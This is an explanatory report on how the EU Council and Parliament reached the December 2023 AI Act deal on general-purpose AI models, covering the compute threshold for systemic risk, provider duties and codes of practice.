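# The EU Council and the December 2023 AI Act deal on general-purpose AI

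## How a divided Council reached a deal

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It sorts AI products by the risk of their use, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses it leaves alone. It also places separate duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. In 2023 most people in the debate called these "foundation models"; OpenAI's GPT-4 is an example. A general-purpose AI system is a product, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that runs on one of these models.

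The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose AI models. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added their own rules, and by December 2023 the governments also disagreed among themselves. The governments and Parliament settled their differences in talks from 6 to 8 December.

### The institutions and the voting rule

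The governments of the 27 member states make law through the Council of the EU, where their ministers adopt legislation jointly with the Parliament. One member state holds the Council's Presidency for six months, chairing the Council and negotiating for it. Spain held the Presidency in the second half of 2023 and Belgium in the first half of 2024. The Presidency gets its negotiating mandate from Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and has to bring the result back to Coreper for endorsement. The Council, the Parliament and the Commission negotiate the text of a law in closed meetings called trilogues.

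The Council adopts laws like the AI Act by qualified majority. At least 55 per cent of member states, or 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and they must hold at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Four or more states can block a law if together they hold more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, France and Italy hold about 47 per cent, so in November 2023 they needed only one more state, of any size, to block the AI Act.

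### Two starting texts

The French Presidency of the Council drafted requirements for general-purpose AI systems in spring 2022, and the member states discussed them on 17 May, as the Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech Presidency reworked them that autumn. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers unanimously adopted the result as part of the general approach, the Council's first common position on the Act.

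*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, paper 14954/22, 2022) is the text that went to ministers. Its Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems that customers might use for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, or build into a high-risk product. These systems would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, but only once the Commission had specified how each requirement should apply to them. The Commission would do this within 18 months of the law's entry into force, through an implementing act, a secondary rule on which the member states' experts vote. The ambassadors said they preferred an implementing act because the member states would "keep the final say". Under Article 4c, a provider would be exempt from these requirements if its instructions excluded every high-risk use, so long as it did so in good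 faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that Article 28b of that position introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text. The article placed duties on the developers of such models whatever the risk category of the eventual product. The Parliament wrote those duties into the law itself and left much less for the Commission to specify.

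The Council's text on general-purpose "systems" and the Parliament's on "models" were closer than those terms suggest. Article 4a of the Council's text applied the rules to a general-purpose system even when a company sold it as a pre-trained model for others to adapt. The institutions differed over what triggered the duties and who decided the details. The Council wanted duties to apply when a system might be put to a high-risk use, with national experts voting on what those duties were, while the Parliament wanted duties to apply to the model itself.

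### The Spanish plan

The Spanish Presidency first tried to join the two texts in a note of 17 October (Council of the EU, 13921/23, 2023), which gave ambassadors "landing zones", or possible compromises, but no legal text. The Presidency suggested basic transparency duties for all foundation models, further duties for "very capable" ones, and duties for general-purpose systems with very many users. It kept the Council's idea that systems that could be put to high-risk uses should meet high-risk requirements. A new AI Office within the Commission would enforce the rules on models.

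Accounts of the trilogue on 24 October differ. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) says an agreement on tiers "initially appeared to be on the cards", with the Parliament giving up its wish for uniform rules on every foundation model. The Presidency's report to ambassadors, the Council of the EU's paper 15688/23 (2023), says the negotiators explored the subject but agreed nothing. The negotiators may well have favoured the same general approach, but no government had yet committed itself to it.

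The Presidency turned the plan into a draft on 5 November. France, Germany and several other governments objected, arguing that the law should regulate AI systems according to their risk and not regulate the underlying models, according to Mangin's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Officials from the Parliament walked out over the change of approach, Brussels Signal reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). By 13 November, the German news service Table.Media had reported in *AI Act* (2023) that the technical talks were cancelled.

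### The case for regulating uses

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany, the three largest member states, circulated a joint paper titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It is short and hastily written, but its argument is better than its reputation suggests.

The Commission had built the Act on the premise that the danger of AI depends on how people use it. The same model can suggest recipes or rank asylum claims, and on this view only the second use calls for heavy rules. In their paper, the three governments likewise located the risk in how people apply AI systems, not in the underlying technology. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, as the Council had a year before. Agence Europe, in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, called the paper a U-turn. It was a U-turn from the mood of late October, but Spain had moved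 further than the three governments from the general approach that all 27 governments had adopted.

They also objected to "un-tested norms", a concern the Presidency had partly supported in its October note. There it conceded that nobody yet had the tools to predict or measure the capabilities of the strongest models, which was why it used the amount of computing used in training as a proxy. It also called knowledge of systemic risks "still evolving". Legislators who write duties into a regulation on that basis may be unable to change them for years.

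The paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of duties, drawing on principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process. Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document setting out what the model can do, where it fails and how its makers tested it for bias and security. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and anyone who noticed a breach could report it. Under the proposal, "no sanctions would be applied initially", but the EU could set up sanctions after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct themselves during an observation period.

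The three governments also opposed two tiers because they feared that customers might trust smaller European providers less if the code bound only the big ones, which were mostly American. Reuters reported this reason, and The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* repeated it.

The word "mandatory" is the paper's weak point, because an obligation that carries no penalty during an observation period of unstated length depends on publicity and goodwill. The paper also does little for a small firm that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model. That firm would have to meet the Act's obligations in full while relying on a model card for its knowledge of the product's most important component.

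### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the replies

Many observers explained the paper by pointing to two start-ups, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for the news site Euractiv, wrote that the three governments did not want to hold back European companies that might challenge their American rivals. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was advising Mistral, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that month that the Act should return to product safety. Mensch also complained that others were extrapolating from Mistral's actual position.

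This is good evidence that the companies wanted what the governments asked for, but weaker evidence that they led the governments to ask for it. Italy signed too, although, as Bertuzzi also pointed out, it had no leading AI start-up to defend.

The Parliament's negotiators said they could not accept a law that unfairly exempted the most powerful AI and left the burden on smaller companies further down the chain. By 27 November they were willing to accept a code alongside basic duties for all models, such as passing technical information to the firms that build on them, and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models that posed systemic risks. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said on 15 November that the law might leave the matter to implementing acts as a last resort, but that delegating was "not the desired scenario".

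AI researchers wrote to the German government on 28 November that an Act weakened by leaving out foundation models would be "a historic failure". Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, accused France, Germany and Italy of giving in to the technology industry's claims and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one (ANSA, *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act*, 2023). Six trade associations, including BSA and CCIA, instead asked the negotiators for co-regulation and objected to new requirements on copyrighted training data.

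### The revised mandate

The Presidency briefly seemed to have given in to France, Germany and Italy. At a technical meeting on 27 November, it told the Parliament that it would offer nothing beyond codes of conduct, and the two sides made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The next day the Presidency sent the ambassadors a note that went beyond codes, the Council of the EU's paper 16097/23 (2023). In it, the Presidency described its proposal as containing "only very limited obligations" together with codes of practice, which providers could follow to show that they met those obligations. Yet the obligations were binding and applied to every general-purpose AI model, and a systemic-risk tier added extra duties. The Presidency had thus kept both the binding obligations and the tier, which the three governments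 had opposed ten days earlier, but offered them codes as the ordinary way to comply.

The two positions are a day apart, most likely for a procedural reason. Until Coreper issued new instructions, the Presidency could hardly promise the Parliament something that the Council's largest members had rejected in writing. The Presidency sought those instructions in its note.

The Presidency asked delegations whether they could accept the proposal on models and systems, let the codes for systemic-risk models cover measurements of energy consumption, as the Parliament wanted, and exempt open-source models that posed no systemic risk. It also asked them to agree to the AI Office and to say where they could accept delegated acts instead of implementing acts. Delegated acts are secondary rules that the Parliament or the Council can object to only after the Commission has made them.

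Coreper "started preparing a revised mandate" on 29 November (Council of the EU, 2023) and approved it on Friday 1 December (Agence Europe, *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*). The debate that day was intense. A second *AI Act* article by Table.Media (2023) reported that France held out for self-regulation, while Germany and Italy were somewhat more flexible, though they had signed the same paper. It also reported that the Presidency said it was confident it could regain the support of all three.

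The note of 28 November is firm evidence of what Spain asked for, but because the ambassadors' exact replies are not public, it is only indirect evidence of what the governments allowed Spain to concede.

### From 6 to 8 December

The trilogue opened at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators met for 22 hours before breaking off on Thursday, and in that first session they reached a provisional deal on general-purpose AI models, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. All providers would have some duties, including publishing a summary of their models' training data. Providers of higher-risk models would have more, including reporting on energy consumption, a point on which Spain had asked the ambassadors for flexibility.

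Disagreement over police use of facial recognition prolonged the talks. The Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, while the Council wanted more freedom for law enforcement. The talks ended late on Friday 8 December, after 36 or 37 hours of negotiation, depending on the account.

Observers disagreed about whose approach to models had won. Agence Europe, writing before the talks had finished, described the deal as close to a Commission compromise between the Spanish tiers and the three governments' codes, though it added that the codes would complement the rules, not replace them. Bertuzzi later portrayed the deal as leaning towards the tiers and reported that Paris, Berlin and Rome received it coldly. On 11 December, President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

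The second reading fits the documents better. The three governments had asked for no tiers, no sanctions at first, and no binding rules on models beyond a model card, but the deal included both tiers and binding rules. Its outline is also recognisably the one in the note of 28 November, so the Presidency ended up close to what it had told the ambassadors it was aiming for.

### Ratification

The provisional agreement was not binding until the Council and Parliament voted on it, and several governments used January to seek changes. They first tried to shape the preamble, because the negotiators had already settled the operative articles. Belgium, which took over the Presidency on 1 January, presented the final text on 24 January. Mangin reports in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* that France and Germany wanted to reopen the question of general-purpose AI, and that some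 governments wanted a smaller role for the AI Office. Belgium refused to make significant changes, offered the text as take-it-or-leave-it, and kept to a tight timetable despite French attempts to delay the ambassadors' vote.

By then France had two objections left, as the digital-policy group Open Future recorded in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024). It thought the threshold for the systemic-risk tier was too low and the duty to summarise training data too broad. The deal had set the threshold at 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of Spain's November figure. Bertuzzi describes French officials looking for enough allies to force concessions or even reject the deal.

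Germany's decision ended the search for enough votes to block the deal. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, whose liberal party had pressed for lighter rules, found no support among the party's coalition partners and announced on 30 January that Germany would vote in favour. Without Germany, France and Italy held about 28 per cent of the EU's population, so they needed at least two more governments, including one from a fairly large country. Italy had just taken the chair of the G7, where AI was high on the agenda, and chose to avoid a public dispute. The French government was divided. The economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted the copyright provisions and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for the police.

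Coreper endorsed the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, though Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that the outcome had been uncertain until the end. France attached what it called strict conditions: the EU should apply the Act without hampering competitive European models, protect trade secrets, spare companies excessive high-risk obligations and reconsider the systemic-risk threshold. The Irish music-rights body IMRO reported in *AI Act definitive text endorsed by EU Member States* that Germany said it would scrutinise how the Commission implemented the law.

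It is somewhat unclear how much France gained in return for its vote. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* says France obtained a regular update of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law. "We have been heard", the French economy ministry said. But the same article quotes a source who counted few last-minute changes to the text. The more tangible gain was a declaration that the Commission made at the meeting. France's later formal statement, the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), says the declaration covered a template for the training-data summary that would balance confidentiality against the rights of copyright holders, and a flexible approach to classifying models as technology advanced. *EU countries reach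 agreement on AI* (2024), by the Italian news agency ANSA, reported that the last doubts had been postponed to the implementation phase, which is a fair description of the bargain.

The Parliament approved the Act in March. According to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024), the final vote took place at a meeting of transport, telecommunications and energy ministers on 21 May 2024. All 27 member states voted in favour, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) and Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the file, quoted in Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). France and Austria put statements on the record. Austria's dealt with facial recognition, data protection and consumer rights. In part of its statement, France again asked the EU to keep updating the parameters for classifying general-purpose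 AI models.

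## The systemic-risk threshold: 10^26 proposed, 10^25 agreed

The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. This threshold is the main parameter that France wanted the EU to keep updating. In November 2023 the Presidency had proposed 10^26, ten times as much. A higher threshold covers fewer models, so the Council's position on this point was more lenient than the Act.

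### Why the threshold counts computing

Models generally become more capable when developers make them larger and train them on more data. Both take more computing, so training compute could stand in for a direct measure of capability. The Presidency had conceded in October that nobody yet had such a measure. Compute is also practical to use, because a company knows roughly how much it will need before training starts but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. According to a recital cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers should know early that a model will cross the threshold because they allocate computing in advance.

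In the Council of the EU's note of 17 October, the Presidency suggested matching the threshold to the strongest models that developers were expected to release in 2024 and 2025, but gave no number. It wanted the law to cover the most advanced models once it took effect. It acknowledged that the idea rested on only very recent research into language models. It wanted the Commission to set out proper methods for measuring capability later and adjust the threshold accordingly.

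The note also suggested two other measures, neither of which became an automatic trigger: the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on a model. The second would have required each company to name the model when it registered its product.

The figure of 10^26 was already in use by then. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces it to a July 2023 research paper on frontier models, which gave 10^26 as an example of a simple rule. On 30 October President Biden used the same number in his executive order on AI to determine which American developers had to report to the government. The Presidency did not explain its choice, but it probably borrowed the figure.

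### The proposal of 28 November

The draft attached to the Council of the EU's note of 28 November gave three grounds for putting a model in the upper tier. The main one was "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs would be presumed to have them.

A model could also qualify through its reach, whatever its training compute. The law would presume a significant impact on the EU market once the provider had made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The AI Office could also decide that a model below both thresholds was equivalent to those above them. The Commission would consider the number of parameters or the training data, the cost of training and the results of performance benchmarks.

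A provider whose model met the compute or reach test had two weeks to notify the Commission. With the notification, it could argue that the model, exceptionally, posed no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bore the burden of proof, and if it did not substantiate its arguments well enough, the Commission would reject them and the model would stay in the tier. If a provider failed to notify, the Commission could itself designate the model as posing systemic risk.

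In October the Presidency first suggested a reach test of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users to identify general-purpose AI systems "at scale", such as a very popular chatbot. The same two figures help to identify "gatekeeper" platforms under the EU's Digital Markets Act. In November the Presidency dropped the end-user figure and applied the business-user figure to models instead.

The customer threshold would have mattered a great deal to smaller companies. Ten thousand business customers is not many for a firm that sells access to a model over the internet, and the model need not be large or especially capable to attract them. A cheap and popular European model could have been placed in the upper tier while a much more powerful one with few customers stayed out. The November proposal was thus more lenient than the final law on computing but stricter on reach.

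### What changed in December

The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft dated 6 December, already contained the lower threshold of 10^25 by the time the trilogue opened. It had also moved the business-user test from the classification rule to an annex.

The published Act follows that design. Under Article 51, a model enters the tier only if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOPs, or if the Commission designates it. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The list is longer than the one in the November draft and includes the types of input and output a model handles, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of end users. A model with at least 10,000 business users is still presumed to have wide reach, but reach is now only one of several criteria, and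 a model's popularity does not oblige its provider to notify the Commission.

Article 52 keeps the two-week deadline and the right to rebut. The deadline now also runs from when a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold, so it can expire before training ends. The Act also lets a provider with new reasons ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider needs robust evidence for its rebuttal, such as benchmark results or an analysis of how capability grows with scale, and must follow the upper tier's rules while the Commission considers its case.

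In the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the Belgian Presidency told ambassadors that the agreed threshold of 10^25 was higher than the Parliament had first wanted and lower than the Council's 10^26. It did not give the Parliament's figure, which does not appear to have been published. The Parliament's position of June 2023 does not help identify that figure, because it contained no compute threshold.

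Kutterer writes that the trilogue considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, but does not say who proposed which. The source for that range is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a think tank's study that assumed a tiered system in order to calculate compliance costs. The study is weak evidence of what the Parliament asked for. Without the Parliament's figure, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the two sides made equal concessions or the Council made most of them.

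### What the factor of ten meant in 2023

A standard approximation for a model's training compute, which can be compared with either threshold, is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

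For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, the estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is below both thresholds. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, like the largest version of Llama 3.1, comes to about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the agreed threshold of 10^25 but well under half of the Council's 10^26.

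OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25. It estimates about 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced on the day the trilogue opened.

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
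| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Gemini Ultra (estimate) | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

A compute test set at 10^26 would probably have caught no model on the market in December 2023. This was consistent with the October note, in which the Presidency wanted to catch the strongest models of the next two years. The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 appears to have been xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, about when the Presidency had expected such models.

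The proposed threshold of 10^26 fitted badly with the Presidency's own definition of very capable models. In October it had described them as models that go beyond the state of the art, but by November the draft covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. GPT-4 was then the obvious example, yet a threshold of 10^26 left it out of the presumption. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 removed the mismatch.

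Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, welcomed the duties in the deal the day after it closed but called even 10^25 too high, because to his knowledge it caught only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others. Google (2023) had argued in a lobbying paper that thresholds based on compute, training data or number of users were all unsuitable. Google had an obvious interest in the matter because Gemini was close to release, but others without that interest have since made similar criticisms of compute thresholds.

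France's opposite complaint, that 10^25 was too low, was understandable in early 2024, because any European company trying to catch up with OpenAI would soon cross a threshold set just below GPT-4. Mistral released Mistral Large on 26 February, less than four weeks after the ambassadors' vote, and Epoch AI's rough estimate puts it slightly above 10^25. Mistral could have used much more compute before crossing a 10^26 threshold, although under the November draft its business customers might have brought it into the tier anyway.

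### Who can move the line

The Council also gave way on how the EU could change the threshold later. In November the Presidency wanted the Commission to do this through implementing acts, on which national experts vote. It listed six provisions where the Parliament and Council disagreed over the type of act, including those for updating the FLOP threshold and the criteria for designation. The Presidency told ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts but expected to concede some of the six.

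The final law uses delegated acts for both. The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts one, but they do not vote. The Parliament or the Council can then object, normally within three months, and the Council needs a qualified majority to do so. A few governments that dislike a new threshold therefore cannot stop it or formally bargain over the number in a committee beforehand.

The Belgian Presidency described the change as a legal clarification, saying that only delegated acts were possible for these two provisions. That explanation is sound, because under the EU treaties implementing acts settle how to apply a law, while a measure that amends part of the law's text has to be a delegated act. The threshold is in Article 51 and the criteria are in Annex XIII, so changing either amends the Act. The governments lost influence they had wanted, but they probably could not have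 kept it without taking the number out of the law.

The Presidency offered them some reassurance in the January note, stressing that the Commission "will be obliged to adapt the threshold" as algorithms and hardware improved. This was a gain over the draft of 6 December, which had only empowered the Commission to make changes. Under Article 51(3) of the Act, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, when necessary, for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art.

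This mattered more to France than the type of act, because its objection to the number became an argument about when to change it. But "when necessary" leaves the timing largely to the Commission. A government could in theory take the Commission to the Court of Justice for failing to act, but would have to show that an update had become necessary and that the Commission had no good reason to wait.

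### How the threshold has aged

Far more models now exceed 10^25 than the handful Hacker counted. Epoch AI had identified over 30 by June 2025. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) also reports a count above 30, for May 2026, but the same site had given 12 a month earlier, and new releases could not plausibly explain that jump. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The exact number is uncertain because many developers do not publish their training compute.

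France and Germany kept pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, though experts and governments had urged one.

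The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), but seems to have left this part of the law unchanged. When negotiators agreed on the reform in May, the Greens in the Parliament welcomed that the rules for AI models like ChatGPT had survived, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps*.

### Higher, lower or a different measure

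The case for a higher threshold starts from the Act's definition of the upper tier, which is for models that match the most advanced ones. A model that would have led the field in 2023 is now well behind. If the threshold stays the same, companies far from the frontier take on duties that legislators designed for the leaders, and the AI Office has to spread its attention over more companies. If the tier should follow the frontier, the threshold needs some kind of update.

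If the threshold were raised to the Council's old figure of 10^26 and developers kept finding ways to train strong models with less computing, some of the most capable models might stay below it. The Commission would then have to designate those models one by one.

The argument for a lower threshold is that a model's danger depends on what it can do. If a certain level of skill in biology or hacking was a systemic risk in 2023, it is still one after better models appear. Developers can also reach that level with less and less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOPs about five months after its release, and with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute after three years.

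The estimate is an average and may not hold for every skill, but even at a much slower rate, dangerous models would soon fall below a fixed threshold. But lowering the threshold to keep up would cover many small developers whose models pose no unusual risk. Society may also have adapted to older capabilities by then, for example by fixing the software flaws that earlier models could find.

So improving efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger, while the growing number of models above 10^25 is a reason to raise it if the aim is to track the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk by possible harm to health, safety or society, but also ties it to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Because the Act combines both aims, no single compute figure can serve them for long.

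That strengthens the case for measuring capability directly, as the Presidency had hoped to do eventually. Article 51 already allows this, since the Commission may use indicators and benchmarks to evaluate high-impact capabilities. Kutterer predicted that a FLOP threshold would become outdated as smaller models improved, but also notes that benchmarks are costly, that evaluators need access to the models and data, and that results for language depend heavily on context. Providers also cannot know a model's score before training it, so a test based only on capability would lose the early warning that makes compute a useful measure.

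The most workable arrangement is probably to keep a fairly low compute threshold above which companies must notify the Commission, and to use capability tests to decide which models stay in the tier. The Act's rebuttal and designation procedures already come close to this. The Commission has said it could add thresholds as well as change the existing one, so it would not have to rely on a single number. But the list of priorities for 2026 that included a review of the compute threshold also put work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had set aside.

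## Duties for model providers and the role of codes of practice

The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Presidency had offered almost all of this before the trilogue opened, and its proposal for models outside the systemic-risk tier was in some ways stricter than the final law.

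### How the duties changed

The Presidency sketched the duties in October 2023 and drafted them as legal text in November. The negotiators then moved several of them.

| Duty | October 2023 | November 2023 | Published Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All models | All models | All models, except some open-source ones |
| Information for companies building on the model | All models | All models | All models, except some open-source ones |
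| Copyright policy and training summary | All models | All models | All models |
| Evaluation | All models | All models | Systemic-risk tier |
| Adversarial testing | Very capable models, by outside experts | No separate duty | Systemic-risk tier |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Very capable models | Systemic-risk tier | Systemic-risk tier |
| Incident reports and cybersecurity | Not listed | Systemic-risk tier | Systemic-risk tier |
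| Marking output as AI-made | AI systems | All models | AI systems |

In the Council of the EU's note of 17 October, the Presidency wanted outside experts to red-team very capable models regularly, with the results going to the AI Office. Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, means trying to make a model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into helping with a cyberattack. The Office would vet the experts and keep a register of them. The Presidency took the idea from the "trusted flaggers" of the EU's Digital Services Act. Online platforms must handle reports of illegal content from these organisations first. Independent auditors or researchers would also check whether providers met their transparency duties.

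The Council of the EU's note of 28 November no longer included outside testers in the list of duties. Providers would have had to describe any adversarial testing they did, but no article required them to do any. The Presidency gave no reason. It probably dropped the idea to make binding duties easier for France, Germany and Italy to accept.

The November draft would still have required all providers to evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, so a small company with a modest model would have had the same duty as OpenAI. In December the negotiators limited this duty to the systemic-risk tier and added adversarial testing. Providers outside that tier must still document the results of their evaluations, but they have no separate duty to carry them out.

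The duty to mark AI-generated content moved from systems to models and then back to systems. Under Article 50, a company whose AI system generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made. A developer that only supplies a model to other firms does not have this duty, but a firm that turns the model into an image generator does. This makes sense because the finished product determines what reaches the public, although small firms may depend on the model's developer for a marking method that works. The Commission published a separate code of practice for this duty on 10 June 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

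The Parliament gained more on energy than the Presidency had proposed, because the final rules also cover models without systemic risk. Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation for these models to include their known or estimated energy consumption.

The Council's own 2022 idea largely disappeared. The November draft still applied adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose. In the Council of the EU's note of 26 January 2024, the Belgian Presidency described a much lighter arrangement. Providers of general-purpose systems would give information to companies building high-risk products, and national authorities would work with the AI Office if they suspected that a system broke the rules.

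### Documentation and copyright

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the amended text, sets out the four duties for ordinary models. The technical documentation includes details of the model's design, training data and computing. It is not public, but the provider must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

Companies that build on the model receive different documents, which must explain its capabilities and limitations well enough for the companies to meet their own obligations, while protecting the provider's trade secrets. For example, a firm that builds a tool for screening job applicants needs to know where the underlying model is unreliable. The documents partly solve the problem that the three governments' paper left with small firms.

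EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has opted out. AI companies rely on this exception when they train models on material from the internet. Article 53 requires them to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate.

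Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, a duty that France thought too broad. Under the recital, numbered 60k in the January draft and 107 in the published Act, the summary should be comprehensive in general terms but not technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets and confidential business information. The duty did not change, so France's protection came from the recital and the template that the Commission had promised.

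The AI Office published that template in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains from which they collected the most content. A newspaper may therefore learn that a developer collected material from its website, but not which articles the developer used. That may be enough to raise questions or begin a claim, but will rarely be enough to prove the claim. The template applies to every provider, whether or not it signs a code of practice.

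### The open-source exemption

The final exemption for open-source models is much narrower than the full exemption the Presidency suggested in November. Under Article 53, providers of these models do not have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies building on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. This makes public much of what the documentation would contain, but not necessarily anything about the training data, which is why the copyright duties remain.

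The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, so a company that gives away such a model has the same duties as one that sells access to it. Mangin reported that several governments still wanted the rules on open source clarified when Belgium presented the final text in January 2024. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines answered some of their questions. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or places extra conditions on companies with very many users. Meta's licence for its Llama models would probably not qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta.

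### Duties in the systemic-risk tier

Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful models. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. They can use their own staff for the testing, since the article does not require the outside experts proposed in the October plan.

They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. Finally, they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Security matters especially for a powerful model, because someone who steals its parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards.

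In November, the Council had offered the duties on risk, incidents and security in nearly the same words. It had also offered a duty to evaluate models, but for every model. Only the explicit duty of adversarial testing went beyond the November draft, and it was milder than the October version.

In November the Presidency wanted to require providers in the upper tier to help the Commission draw up codes of practice. The negotiators removed this obligation, and under the final law the AI Office can invite providers to take part but cannot make them.

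### What following a code proves

Phrases such as "adequate" cybersecurity leave a provider unsure how much it must do. A code of practice can give more detail. Under Article 56 (amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 56*), the AI Office facilitates the drafting. It may invite providers and national authorities to participate, while academics, civil society and other companies may support the process. The Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, should aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

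A provider can use a code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that a provider that signed the code has broken the law. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have a stronger effect. They create a presumption of conformity, so a provider that follows one counts as compliant on the points it covers unless the authority shows otherwise. No such standard yet exists for general-purpose AI models.

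A provider that declines the code has the same legal duties as one that follows it, but must work out its own methods and demonstrate to the Commission that they are "alternative adequate means of compliance".

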